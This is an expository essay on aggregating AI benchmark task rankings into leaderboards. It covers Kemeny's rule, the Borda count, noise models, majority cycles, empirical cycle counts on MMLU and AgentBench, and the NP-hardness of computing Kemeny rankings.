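A-B-C is the most likely order in both columns, as it must be. A model's chance of being the best is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders that put it first. With *p* = 0.7, A has a 62% chance of being the best and B has 37%. With *p* = 0.55, A has 40% and B has 44%, because B-A-C and B-C-A are both fairly likely while A-C-B isn't. B overtakes A when *p* falls below about 0.59.

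According to Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, Young's own analysis was flawed because it treated the pairs as fully independent, which allows the true comparisons to contain cycles. Procaccia and colleagues redid the analysis assuming a true ranking without cycles. They found that the candidate most likely to be best is at the top of a Kemeny ranking when the tasks' comparisons are almost always right, and is a Borda winner when they are barely better than chance.

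They also looked at shortlists, which many people use leaderboards to make. Someone who plans to test three models on their own data wants the three most likely to include the best one. Under high noise, these are the three with the highest Borda scores, which are also the best guess at the true top three. In their experiments, taking the top of the most likely order did poorly at these goals, including at realistic noise levels. So even if we accept the Mallows model completely, it supports Kemeny's rule for estimating a complete order, but not necessarily for choosing a model or a shortlist.

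### Does the noise model fit a benchmark?

The assumption that every pair is equally hard to order is clearly false for AI models. A task is much more likely to rank the best model above the worst than above the second best. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* lets the probability of a correct judgement vary between pairs, and the resulting rule isn't Kemeny's. This rule may not rank a Condorcet winner first, and its ranking can change with the assumed probabilities.

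Suppose the log-odds of ordering a pair correctly grow in proportion to the number of places between the two models in the true order. The most likely order then minimises a sum in which each reversed pair adds its gap in places instead of 1. In the five-task example, A-B-C now has a total of 6, because the two B-C-A tasks each reverse one pair with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 2. B-A-C has a total of 5, because each task reverses one pair with a gap of 1. B-A-C is also the Borda order, because each task's gap-weighted sum equals half the sum of the squared differences between the models' ranks in the task's order and the candidate order, and sorting the models by average rank minimises this over all tasks.

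The same likelihood argument leads to Kemeny's rule if all pairs are equally hard to order and to the Borda count if difficulty falls steadily with distance. Real benchmarks probably fall somewhere between these cases, and I don't think the argument gives much reason to prefer either rule.

Tasks also differ in reliability. A test with 2,000 questions should order the models more accurately than one with 50. If task *k* has its own probability *p*ₖ of ordering a pair of models correctly, the derivation still holds, but each task's Kendall distance is multiplied by ln(*p*ₖ/(1 − *p*ₖ)). A task that is right 90% of the time then has a weight of 2.20, more than five times the 0.41 for a task that is right 60% of the time. These probabilities are hard to estimate. If we judge a task's reliability by its agreement with the other tasks, a task that measures an unusual skill will look unreliable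 and get a lower weight.

The model also assumes that errors are independent across tasks, but Lanctot and colleagues note that tasks in multi-task benchmarks are often correlated. If *p* is 0.6 and one task ranks X above Y, the odds that X is truly better are 1.5 to 1. If ten near-identical tasks all rank X above Y, the formula gives odds of about 58 to 1, although the other nine tasks add almost no information. Duplicated tasks can therefore change the ranking as well as make us too confident in it.

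Independence also fails within a task, because an error in one model's score affects all of that model's comparisons at once. Suppose A is first among 20 models on nine tasks and last on the tenth because the grader couldn't read its answers' format. B is second on the nine tasks and first on the tenth. The Mallows model assigns the tenth task's ranking an extremely low probability, since it reverses 19 pairs. But the failed assumption does little harm to Kemeny's rule here, because A still beats every other model by nine tasks to one and stays first. The Borda count puts B first, with a rank sum of 19 against A's 29. If A's failure reflects a real weakness instead, you might prefer the Borda result.

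### Is there one true order?

The most basic assumption is that a true order exists. In a jury trial or a search for the most stable molecule, the voters are trying to find a fact. A benchmark that combines coding, translation and summarisation tasks has no obvious true order. If a coding specialist wins the coding tasks and loses the others, the Mallows model treats either its few wins or its many losses as errors, when in fact it is good at coding and worse at the other tasks.

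Elkind and Shah argue that comparisons on several qualities can produce cycles in the truth itself, so they don't require the truth to be an order. Each pair of models has a true winner, each voter reports that winner with probability *p*, and a voter's reports may form a cycle. The pairs are then fully independent, so the most likely truth is the majority winner of each pair, even if those winners form a cycle. On the nine-task profile from Zhang and Hardt, the most likely truth is that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kemeny's rule gives A-B-C there because it has to return an order, not because the data alone show that C's win over A was a mistake.

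Elkind and Shah define the best candidate in this setting as one that truly beats all the others, if there is one. When voters are very accurate, the most likely best candidate is one whose pairwise defeats have the smallest total margin, a rule due to Nicolaus Tideman. In the nine-task profile, A loses to C by a margin of 1, B loses to A by 3 and C loses to B by 5, so A wins under this rule. When voters are very inaccurate, the most likely best candidate is again a Borda winner. Tideman and Borda winners are both easy to compute, unlike a Kemeny ranking.

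Even if the models have no true order, the Kemeny ranking still summarises the tasks that someone chose to include. It has the properties in the theorem, which doesn't assume a true order. Calling the ranking a summary is a more modest claim than calling it an estimate of which model is really best, but it's easier to defend when a benchmark's tasks are very different.

### Every pair counts the same

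Under Kendall distance, swapping places 1 and 2 on a leaderboard with 105 models counts as much as swapping places 104 and 105. Most readers care far more about the top, but only 45 of the 5,460 pairs of models are within the top ten.

Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, identify two main shortcomings of Kendall distance. The first is that it gives a swap near the top of a ranking the same weight as a swap near the bottom. In web search, their example, the first result gets many more clicks than the second, while results lower down differ much less. The second is that it treats all alternatives alike, although whoever runs the ranking may prefer some of them, as a search engine with sponsored links might. For a leaderboard that is supposed to be impartial, this second property seems more like an advantage.

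Treating all positions equally does less harm than it seems to, because a model or group of models that beats all the others always ranks above them. Pairs lower in the ranking can therefore affect the top only when majority cycles connect them to it.

Still, there are several ways to give the top more weight. *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation (2012)* traces the problem to Kendall distance counting every swap of neighbours equally. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation (2012)* gives the swap at each position its own weight and defines the distance between two rankings as the smallest total weight of swaps that turns one into the other. For example, let swapping places 1 and 2 have weight 2, and swapping places 2 and 3 have weight 1. Going from A-B-C to C-B-A then totals 4 through A-C-B and C-A-B, but 5 through B-A-C and B-C-A, so the distance is 4. Under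 plain Kendall distance, both routes total 3. The axioms that single out Kendall distance rule out such differences between routes, so the weighted version needs a looser axiom, under which distances only have to add up along at least one route.

The costs are hard to choose. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice (2019)* discusses a similar position-weighted distance by Kumar and Vassilvitskii, which has *n* − 1 parameters for *n* candidates, and remarks that it isn't obvious how to tune them. Its alternative has a single parameter *k*. The distance is the number of sets of up to *k* models in which the two rankings put different models first. With *k* = 2 this is Kendall distance. With *k* = 3, exchanging the top two of 105 models changes the best model in that pair and in all 103 sets that add a third model, giving a distance of 104. Exchanging the models in places 104 and 105 gives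 a distance of 1. Aveni and colleagues generalise this by letting the user choose a weight for each size of set and for each model.

These rules can reverse a majority. Suppose two tasks rank the models A-B-C, four rank them B-A-C and three rank them C-A-B. A beats B by five to four and C by six to three, so it is the Condorcet winner. The Kemeny ranking is A-B-C, with 10 disagreements against 11 for B-A-C. With *k* = 3, the weighted total is 17 for A-B-C and 16 for B-A-C, so B leads. This happens because three of A's five wins over B come on tasks where C is first and A and B compete only for second place, and these wins now count half as much as the other two.

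Any rule that minimises a sum of distances is consistent, and it is neutral if the distance treats the models alike. By the theorem, a rule with both properties that differs from Kemeny's must fail the Condorcet property on some profile. Whether that is a drawback depends on the leaderboard. I think ranking B first is quite reasonable in this example, since B is first on four tasks and A on only two.

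A less drastic option is to keep Kemeny's rule but give the top ranks more weight when evaluating the result. Lanctot and colleagues do this when they compare ranking algorithms against a known true order. Their error measure is a weighted combination of the share of the true top *k* that a ranking misses and a normalised Kendall distance. With *n* models, the missed share has weight (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1), which is 98% for 105 models and a top three.

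### Small wins and large losses

Kemeny's rule also ignores how much a model wins by. Suppose X scores 80.1 and Y scores 80.0 on each of six tasks, and X scores 50 and Y scores 70 on each of three others. X averages 70.1 and Y averages 76.7. If these are the only two models, Kemeny's rule still ranks X first, by six wins to three, and so does the Borda count.

Adding other models can make the two rules disagree. Suppose five more models score below 80 on the six tasks and between 50 and 70 on the three. X beats Y and each of the five by six tasks to three, so it is the Condorcet winner and stays first under Kemeny's rule. But Y is six places ahead of X on each of the three tasks, so the rank sums are 15 for Y and 27 for X, and the Borda count puts Y first. The Borda count partly reflects the size of a score gap because it counts the models inside the gap, so it also depends on which models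 are included.

The standard argument for Kemeny's rule, and for any other ordinal method, is that scores on different tasks aren't comparable. Lanctot and colleagues list not needing score normalisation among the benefits of voting methods.

This defence explains why we might not want to add up the 20-point gaps, but it doesn't explain why a gap of 0.1 should count as a win. On a test with 1,000 questions, 0.1 points is one question, and we can tell from that task alone that this is within the noise. If we treat such gaps as ties, X and Y tie on six tasks, Y wins three, and Y comes first. I think that is the better result, and getting it requires only an estimate of the noise in each task.

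We can also count the size of a win by making the penalty for reversing a pair equal to the difference between the two models' scores on that task, instead of 1. The margin between two models is then the difference between their total scores. These margins can't form a cycle, so ranking by average score gives the smallest total penalty. Averaging and Kemeny's rule are therefore the same method with different penalties for a disagreement.

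One compromise is to count a win fully when the gap is at least 5 points and proportionally less when the gap is smaller. X's six wins would then count 0.02 each, or 0.12 in total, against 3 for Y. The cap stops a single task with a huge spread from deciding the leaderboard. However, choosing a suitable cap for every metric brings back some of the scale problem that rankings were meant to avoid.

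We can weight the tasks by multiplying each task's Kendall distance by a weight, for example so that 40 coding tasks count as much in total as 5 translation tasks. The margins become weighted margins, and the rule is otherwise unchanged. An unweighted benchmark has implicit weights too, since including eight times as many coding tasks gives coding eight times the votes.

### Groups that disagree

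Kemeny's rule uses only the pairwise counts, so it gives the same ranking for any two profiles with the same counts, however much the profiles otherwise differ. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what the counts leave out. It studies LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. LMArena ranks AI models with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a single quality score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores.

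In their example, users rank six models, *a* to *f*. In the first profile there are two groups:

| Share of users | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60% | *a*-*b*-*c*-*d*-*e*-*f* |
| 40% | *f*-*e*-*d*-*c*-*b*-*a* |

In the second profile there are ten groups of 10% each, with more mixed tastes:

| Groups 1 to 5 | Groups 6 to 10 |
|---|---|
| *a*-*b*-*c*-*f*-*d*-*e* | *a*-*d*-*e*-*f*-*c*-*b* |
| *c*-*b*-*d*-*f*-*e*-*a* | *a*-*d*-*e*-*f*-*b*-*c* |
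| *c*-*d*-*a*-*f*-*b*-*e* | *b*-*c*-*e*-*f*-*a*-*d* |
| *a*-*e*-*b*-*f*-*d*-*c* | *b*-*c*-*e*-*f*-*d*-*a* |
| *b*-*e*-*d*-*f*-*a*-*c* | *a*-*c*-*d*-*f*-*e*-*b* |

In both profiles, each of the 15 pairs splits 60 to 40 in favour of the alphabetically earlier model. The Bradley-Terry ranking is therefore *a* to *f* for both. The Kemeny ranking is the same, because that order agrees with every majority.

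Suppose a user tries the top three models. In the second profile this works for everyone, because each group's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. In the first profile, 40% of users find only the three models they like least, so Haghtalab and colleagues would rather have *f* near the top to give this large minority something to choose.

They formalise this as *local stability*. The top *k* of a ranking is locally stable if there is no model outside it that more than 1/*k* of users prefer to every model inside it. In the first profile, 40% of users prefer *f* to *a*, *b* and *c*, which is above the 33% limit for *k* = 3, so the top three is not locally stable. In the second profile, nobody prefers an outside model to all of the top three, so it is locally stable. Ideally, a ranking should be locally stable at every *k*.

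Their method builds the top *k* in rounds. Each round picks a small set of models that suits many of the users whom earlier rounds left unsatisfied, and the final selection combines these sets. The number of comparisons needed per user is roughly proportional to *k*, up to logarithmic factors. The proven guarantee is loose, since the share of users who prefer a model outside the selection could be about 16 times the ideal limit. The method did much better than this guarantee in experiments based on LMArena data, while the standard Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes violated stability.

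The same thing can happen with tasks. If six coding tasks rank the models *a* to *f* and four creative writing tasks rank them in reverse, the writing tasks cancel four of the coding tasks, and the Kemeny ranking is the same as the coding ranking. Someone looking for a writing assistant would then see the models in the reverse of the order the writing tasks gave.

Changing the distance doesn't help here. If more than half the tasks have exactly the same ranking, any rule that minimises a sum of distances returns that ranking, provided the distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Moving a distance d away from that ranking adds d to the sum for each task in the majority and subtracts at most d for each of the others. To serve both groups, a leaderboard needs a different goal, such as local stability, or separate rankings for coding and writing. For a benchmark I would usually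 choose separate rankings, since the task categories are known in advance and readers can look up the ranking they need. This is harder for LMArena because its users aren't labelled by taste.

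## Do benchmark tasks agree enough to support one order?

The Kemeny ranking can be easy to find even when tasks disagree a lot. If the pairwise majorities contain no ties or cycles, the order that follows all of them is the only Kemeny ranking, because any other order reverses at least one majority, and each reversal adds that majority's margin to the total disagreement.

Counting how many opponents each model beats on a majority of tasks shows whether the majorities support one ranking. Without ties, the majorities among *n* models are free of cycles exactly when these counts are *n* − 1, *n* − 2 and so on down to 0, and sorting by the count then gives the ranking. In the nine-task profile from Zhang and Hardt, A, B and C each beat one opponent, so the majorities form a cycle.

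### The two-thirds threshold

Majority preferences cannot form a cycle if more than two thirds of the tasks agree on the order of every pair of models. With nine tasks, that means at least seven must agree. Suppose A beats B on at least seven tasks, and B beats C on at least seven. At most two tasks put B above A and at most two put C above B, so at least five rank the three models A-B-C. C is then above A on at most four tasks. One of the two must win at least seven, so A beats C. Because no pair is tied, any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too.

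If more than two thirds of the tasks agree on the order of each pair of models, the majority order is the Kemeny ranking. The threshold can't be any lower, because three tasks that rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B split every pair exactly two to one, and their majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, shows that finding a Kemeny ranking can be very hard when at least one pair doesn't exceed this threshold.

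The nine-task profile fails the condition. B beats C on seven tasks, but A beats B on only six and C beats A on only five. Real leaderboards will nearly always fail it too, because two models of similar strength split the tasks about evenly. In the HELM Long Context table, Llama 4 Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three tasks out of five, and the condition requires four. A benchmark can fail the condition without containing a cycle. If one order agrees with every majority, that order is the unique Kemeny ranking, even if every majority is only five to four.

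### Patterns that prevent cycles

A cycle among three models also requires each of them to rank first among the three on some task, second on another and last on a third. In the nine-task profile, A is first on tasks 1 to 4, second on tasks 8 and 9, and last on tasks 5 to 7. B and C also take all three places. If any of the three models never comes first, never comes second or never comes last, there is no cycle. The economist Amartya Sen published this condition in 1966, and some better-known patterns are special cases of it.

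Rankings are *single-peaked* if we can place the models along a line so that each voter has a favourite and ranks the other models lower the further they lie from it on either side. Gordienko and colleagues give an example in *Beyond Arrow*, with three metrics as the voters on MMLU's Human Aging questions:

| Metric | GPT-4-1106-Preview | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 85.7% | 83.4% | 76.2% |
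| Time in seconds (lower is better) | 0.472 | 0.406 | 0.380 |
| Output length in bytes (lower is better) | 1.027 | 1.000 | 1.013 |

With the three models placed on a line, the left one ranks first on accuracy, the right one on time, and the middle one, GPT-4-0613, on length. GPT-4-0613 is never last, and it beats each of the other two models on two of the three metrics, so it comes first overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo comes second and GPT-4-1106-Preview third.

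With an odd number of voters, there is always a model that beats every other in a majority vote. If we sort the voters by where their favourites lie on the line, the middle voter's favourite beats any model to its right, because the middle voter and everyone to the left of that voter prefer it. The same argument works for models to its left. The rankings are still single-peaked after we remove the winner, so repeating the argument gives a second place, a third place and so on.

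Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of two or more models can be split into two blocks so that each task ranks one block entirely above the other. Suppose three tasks rank two coding models, C1 and C2, and two writing models, W1 and W2, as C1-C2-W1-W2, C2-C1-W2-W1 and W1-W2-C1-C2. Each task puts one pair entirely above the other, and the majority order is C1-C2-W1-W2. Among any three of these models, there is one that every task ranks either above both of the others or below both. With an odd number of tasks, that model beats both others by majority or loses to both, so the three can't form a cycle.

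Nearly identical task rankings also support one order. If every two rankings are at Kendall distance 1 or less, they can differ only in the order of one pair of neighbouring models. For example, some tasks might rank the models A-B-C-D and the others A-C-B-D, so the majority only has to settle B against C. This can fail at distance 2. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are all at distance 2 from each other, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

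*Single-crossing* rankings may be a more natural pattern for benchmark tasks. Here the tasks, rather than the models, are listed in order, perhaps from easy to hard, and each pair of models changes order at most once along the list. With an odd number of tasks, the middle task agrees with the majority on every pair of models, so its ranking is the Kemeny ranking. De, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, note that the Kemeny ranking is unique for single-peaked and single-crossing rankings if the number of voters (here, tasks) is odd.

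The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) covers about ten such patterns, but according to *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015), real elections almost never fit them exactly. One unusual task among fifty can break a pattern without creating a cycle. Computing a leaderboard's majorities and counting the wins is simpler than checking for a pattern, but the patterns help explain why cycles are rarer in real data than in random rankings.

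### Metrics as voters on MMLU

Gordienko and colleagues counted cycles in HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU. Their voters are metrics within a subject, not tasks. Four of the six metrics are versions of accuracy that differ in how strictly an answer's format must match, and the other two are running time and output length. The study combined 83 sets of three to nine models with all 42 sets of three to six metrics, which gives 198,702 profiles over the 57 subjects.

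The pairwise majorities were transitive in 93.65% of these profiles, so they fit one order, possibly with ties. For random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics, the figure is 66.64%. The gap depends heavily on the number of models. With three models and three metrics, it is small (98.3% against 94.4%) because three random rankings of three models rarely form a cycle. With nine models and three metrics, the figures are 80.0% and 14.2%.

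The choice of metrics also matters a lot. These are the shares of profiles with each property when there are three metrics:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The 100% isn't surprising, since the accuracy metrics are nearly copies of each other. For the same reason, two accuracy metrics usually outvote one efficiency metric, so the majority order is close to the accuracy ranking. Only the last row combines three rankings that differ substantially, and about one profile in five fails there.

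Gordienko and colleagues also report cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this does not show that cycles are common. They used a slightly different set of six metrics and counted a subject if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three models. With 22 models, there are 1,540 ways to choose three models and 20 ways to choose three metrics, so each subject has about 30,000 chances to produce a cycle.

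They repeated the analysis on two collections of datasets for conventional classifiers:

| Collection | Classifiers | Datasets | Metrics | Complete majority order | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB | 6 | 63 | Accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | 7 | 80 | Accuracy, training time and prediction time | 40 | 61 |

On OpenML, only four datasets have single-peaked, group-separable or nearly identical rankings, so most of the 40 complete orders come from datasets with none of these patterns. The accuracy and speed rankings produce a Condorcet winner on 61 datasets (76%), which is no more often than three random rankings of seven classifiers would. On PMLB, 95% of datasets have a Condorcet winner, compared with 80% expected from random rankings of six classifiers.

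Even if the majorities form a transitive order, that order may depend on which questions were in the test. Gordienko and colleagues checked this on MMLU with accuracy, time and length as the voters. For the 3,825 of 4,731 profiles that were transitive, they drew 10,000 random samples of each subject's questions with replacement and recalculated all three metrics. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the full order stayed the same in 75.6%. The check covers noise from the questions but not the choice of metrics or subjects, and it leaves out the profiles that were not transitive.

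None of this measures how well tasks agree. Accuracy and speed often conflict, whereas the same models tend to do well on tasks that all measure accuracy, so we should expect fewer cycles among tasks. But a public leaderboard usually has far more than nine models, many of them nearly equal, and each extra model makes cycles and ties more likely.

### Tasks as voters

There is less evidence on tasks, and most of it is about which system comes first. Gordienko and colleagues looked for a Condorcet winner on MMLU, this time with subjects as voters, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) applied voting rules to game-playing agents on Atari, agents in a simulated 3D world, and language models on AgentBench, which tests them on tasks such as web shopping and database use. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues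 (2022) applied voting rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE in *Vote'n'Rank*.

| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22 | 57 | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,507 | 24 | Yes |
| Atari | 8 | 54 | Yes |
| AgentBench | 25 | 8 | Yes |
| GLUE | 30 | 9 and a diagnostic set | Yes |
| SuperGLUE | 22 | 8 and two diagnostic sets | No |
| 3D world, one attempt per task | 150 | 46 | No |

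The most striking result is that BIG-Bench Hard has a Condorcet winner, because random rankings of 4,507 models would almost never produce one. This suggests that the tasks share a strong common signal, at least at the top of the ranking.

In the Atari data, the task rankings all differ but still support a nearly strict order. No two of the 54 games put the agents in the same order, which surprised Lanctot and colleagues, since most of the agents are variants of one algorithm. However, eight agents have 40,320 possible orders, so the lack of repeats is weak evidence of disagreement. If one agent beats another by winning more games against it, and a tie counts as half a win, the agents beat 7, 6, 5, 3.5, 3.5, 2, 1 and 0 opponents. The only departure from a strict order is the tie between A3C and Dueling DDQN, which each win 27 games against the other.

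AgentBench supports a single order less clearly. GPT-4 is first on seven of the eight tasks and beats all 24 other models, and the next five models beat 23, 22, 21, 20 and 19. From seventh place down, the win counts include half wins and repeated values, so the pairwise majorities there contain ties and possibly cycles. Ties are easy to get with only eight tasks, because two models can win four each.

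In the 3D world, the outcome depends on how many attempts the agents get at each task. There is no Condorcet winner with one attempt, but the same agent beats all the others with two, three, five or eight. With 13 attempts, a different agent beats or ties all the others. The agents differ mainly in architecture and training settings, so many of them are probably close in ability.

SuperGLUE has no Condorcet winner when its tasks count equally, but other weights can create one. For example, Google's T5 wins if two of the question-answering tasks each get half the weight. Rofin and colleagues found winning weights for 10 of the 22 systems. This is a weak test, because any system that leads a task wins when that task gets all the weight. Still, *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found no model that stays on top across different combinations of SuperGLUE's tasks.

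So first place is often clear, while the order further down often isn't. None of these works reports how often the full majority order over tasks is free of cycles, so we don't know how often Kemeny's rule has a real conflict to resolve. Some of the conflicts are probably noise. Lanctot and colleagues found a cycle in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where the voters are people. GPT4All beat RWKV by 2 votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by 2. A two-vote margin is too small to show that ChatGLM is better than GPT4All.

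### Several equally good orders

Kemeny's rule doesn't always return a single order. De and colleagues give the extreme case of two tasks with exactly opposite rankings. For any two models, each task ranks a different one higher, so every possible order has the same total disagreement and is a Kemeny ranking.

Madarasi notes that with two tasks, the Kemeny rankings are exactly the orders that preserve the order of every pair on which the tasks agree. If the tasks rank four models A-B-C-D and B-A-D-C, they agree that A and B are above C and D but disagree about A against B and C against D, so there are four Kemeny rankings. Twenty models in ten such swapped pairs would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 Kemeny rankings.

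A single tie can produce more than one Kemeny ranking. On Atari, swapping A3C and Dueling DDQN doesn't change the Kemeny score, so there are two Kemeny rankings. Lanctot and colleagues print only the one with A3C ahead, although the Borda count puts Dueling DDQN ahead. Printing just one is normal, but a reader would think that the data favour A3C.

Cycles can also produce several optimal rankings when no pair ties. If three tasks rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, those three orders are also the three Kemeny rankings, because the margins are equal and reversing any one of them breaks the cycle. Equal margins are more likely with few tasks, since margins are then small whole numbers.

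Nearly optimal orders also matter because they can differ greatly from the Kemeny ranking. In the nine-task profile, A-B-C is the only Kemeny ranking, with 10 disagreements against 12 for B-C-A. If A and B swapped places on one of the first four tasks, the two orders would tie, even though A is first in one and last in the other.

### What a leaderboard can report instead

If there are only a few Kemeny rankings, a leaderboard can list them all. De and colleagues give algorithms that return as many optimal rankings as the user asks for, or rankings within a chosen factor of the smallest total, in about the time it takes to find one. The user can then choose between them on grounds the tasks don't cover, such as price. *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2021) instead studies how to find a set of optimal or near-optimal rankings that are as different as possible. For a leaderboard, this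 seems more useful than a long list of orders that differ only near the bottom, because it shows how far a model's place could move.

A more compact option is a partial order, which keeps only the pairs that every Kemeny ranking puts in the same order. Readers may find a range of ranks easier to follow. In the earlier example with one A-B-C task and one B-C-A task, A could come anywhere from first to third, B first or second, and C second or third. Only B above C is settled. Working this out can take a lot of computation, since even checking that a given Kemeny ranking is unique is computationally hard. A partial order also leaves pairs unordered only when rankings tie exactly for best. If one ranking is best by a single disagreement, the partial order is complete and looks far more certain than it should.

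Gordienko and colleagues propose a procedure that needs only the pairwise majorities. If these form a complete order, the procedure reports it. If not, it checks for a model that beats all the others (a *Condorcet winner*). If there is none, it reports the *Smith set*, the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group, along with the conflicting results inside it. The reader can choose from this shortlist, for example by picking the most accurate model. On OpenML, 19 of the 80 datasets have no Condorcet winner, and on 18 of those the shortlist is smaller than the full list.

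Repeating the last step on the remaining models divides a leaderboard into tiers. On Atari, each agent has its own tier except A3C and Dueling DDQN, which share one. The tiers never contradict a Kemeny ranking, because if every model in a group beats every model outside it, Kemeny's rule puts that group first, and the same applies to the models that are left. The tiers also don't depend on which optimal ranking a program returns.

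The drawback is that the first tier can be very large. It contains all three models in the nine-task profile and all four in the earlier eleven-task example, although Kemeny's rule gives a unique order in both. A tie can also put a weaker model in a higher tier, because each member of a tier must beat every model in the tiers below outright.

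## How hard is an exact Kemeny ranking to compute?

Three models have six possible orders, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. A computer that checks a billion orders per second would take about 4 milliseconds to check every order for ten models and about 77 years for twenty.

These counts don't prove that the problem is hard, though. The Borda count also picks one of 2.4 quintillion orders, and it only has to add up ranks and sort. A closer comparison is the *footrule* distance, which adds up how many places each model moves between two rankings. *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) gives a fast method for finding the order with the smallest total footrule distance to a set of rankings. It works because putting a model in fourth place adds the same amount to the total wherever the other models go, so the task is to match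 models to places with the smallest total. Under Kendall distance, a model's contribution depends on which models are above it, so we can't calculate it for each place separately.

A method is *fast* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked fast. An NP-hard problem is *NP-complete* if its own proposed solutions can be checked fast. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

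To fit these definitions, Kemeny's rule has to become the yes-or-no question of whether any order has at most *b* disagreements with the task rankings. A proposed order is quick to check because its total disagreements can be computed from the pairwise counts. Researchers prove hardness with a *reduction*, which translates every instance of a known NP-complete problem into a benchmark whose Kemeny ranking gives the answer to that instance.

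### Turning any set of arrows into a benchmark

The first hardness proof started from the *feedback arc set* problem, which is to find the fewest arrows to reverse in a set of dots joined by arrows so that no cycle remains. A Kemeny ranking solves a weighted version of this problem, because it reverses the majorities with the smallest total margin. But a hardness proof has to go in the other direction and turn any set of dots and arrows into a benchmark whose majorities match the arrows exactly.

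A 1953 construction by McGarvey produces any chosen pattern of pairwise wins between models, using two tasks for each win. To make A beat B among four models, it adds one task that ranks them A-B-C-D and one that ranks them D-C-A-B. Both tasks put A above B, and they disagree about every other pair, so only the margin of A over B changes, rising by 2. Three copies of both tasks give a margin of 6. Enough tasks can therefore produce any pattern of even margins. Any pattern of odd margins is also possible, because after one arbitrary task the changes still needed are all even.

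If every arrow has a margin of 2, an order's total disagreement is a fixed amount plus 2 for each arrow it reverses. A Kemeny ranking therefore reverses as few arrows as possible, which solves the feedback arc set problem. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) used this connection in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* to prove that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard.

This proof needs more tasks as the number of models grows. Later constructions need far fewer than McGarvey's, but the number still has to grow almost in proportion to the number of models. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) shows that three tasks can't produce every majority pattern once there are eight models. Most benchmarks have a fixed set of tasks and a growing list of models, so the 1989 result left open whether Kemeny's rule is hard when the number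 of tasks is fixed.

### From four tasks to seven

One task is trivial, and so are two, because either task's ranking is then a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for four tasks and for every larger even number. Their trick is to put an extra model in the middle of every arrow. Suppose we want the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With X, Y and Z as the midpoints of these three arrows, the four tasks are:

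| Task | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A-X-B-Y-C-Z |
| 2 | C-Z-B-Y-A-X |
| 3 | Z-A-X-B-Y-C |
| 4 | Y-C-X-B-Z-A |

Tasks 1 and 2 both rank each original model directly above the midpoint of its outgoing arrow, and they disagree about every other pair. Tasks 3 and 4 do the same for each midpoint and the model its arrow points to. Together, the four tasks produce the cycle A-X-B-Y-C-Z-A with a margin of 2 at every step, and all other pairs tie. Reversing either half of an arrow breaks the same cycles as reversing the whole arrow, so the fewest reversals needed is the same as before. The same construction works for any drawing and always needs just four tasks. For six or eight tasks, we can add one or two pairs of tasks with opposite rankings, which leaves every margin unchanged.

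The trick fails for an odd number of tasks because no pair can then tie, so there is an arrow between every two models. In 2006, Noga Alon and Vincent Conitzer each proved that the feedback arc set problem is still NP-hard under that restriction, which had been an open question since 1992. Bachmeier and colleagues then showed that seven tasks can produce a slightly modified version of Conitzer's patterns. That proved NP-hardness for every odd number of tasks from seven up and left only three and five open. Three tasks can't produce some of Conitzer's patterns, so that case needed a new construction.

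### Three tasks

In July 2026, 25 years after Dwork and colleagues raised the question, Peters proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard for three tasks. The proof is a reduction from *maximum cut*, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them.

For each vertex, the reduction creates six blocks of models, A to F, with *M* models in each. The three tasks rank the blocks as follows:

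| Task | Order of the blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A-E-F-B-C-D |
| 2 | B-D-F-A-C-E |
| 3 | C-D-E-A-B-F |

By majority, each block beats the blocks that come later in the alphabet, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Every majority is two to one. Of the 720 possible orders of the six blocks, only A-B-C-D-E-F and D-A-E-B-F-C reverse as few as three majorities. Any Kemeny ranking must use one of these two orders for each vertex. The first represents the left side of the cut and the second the right.

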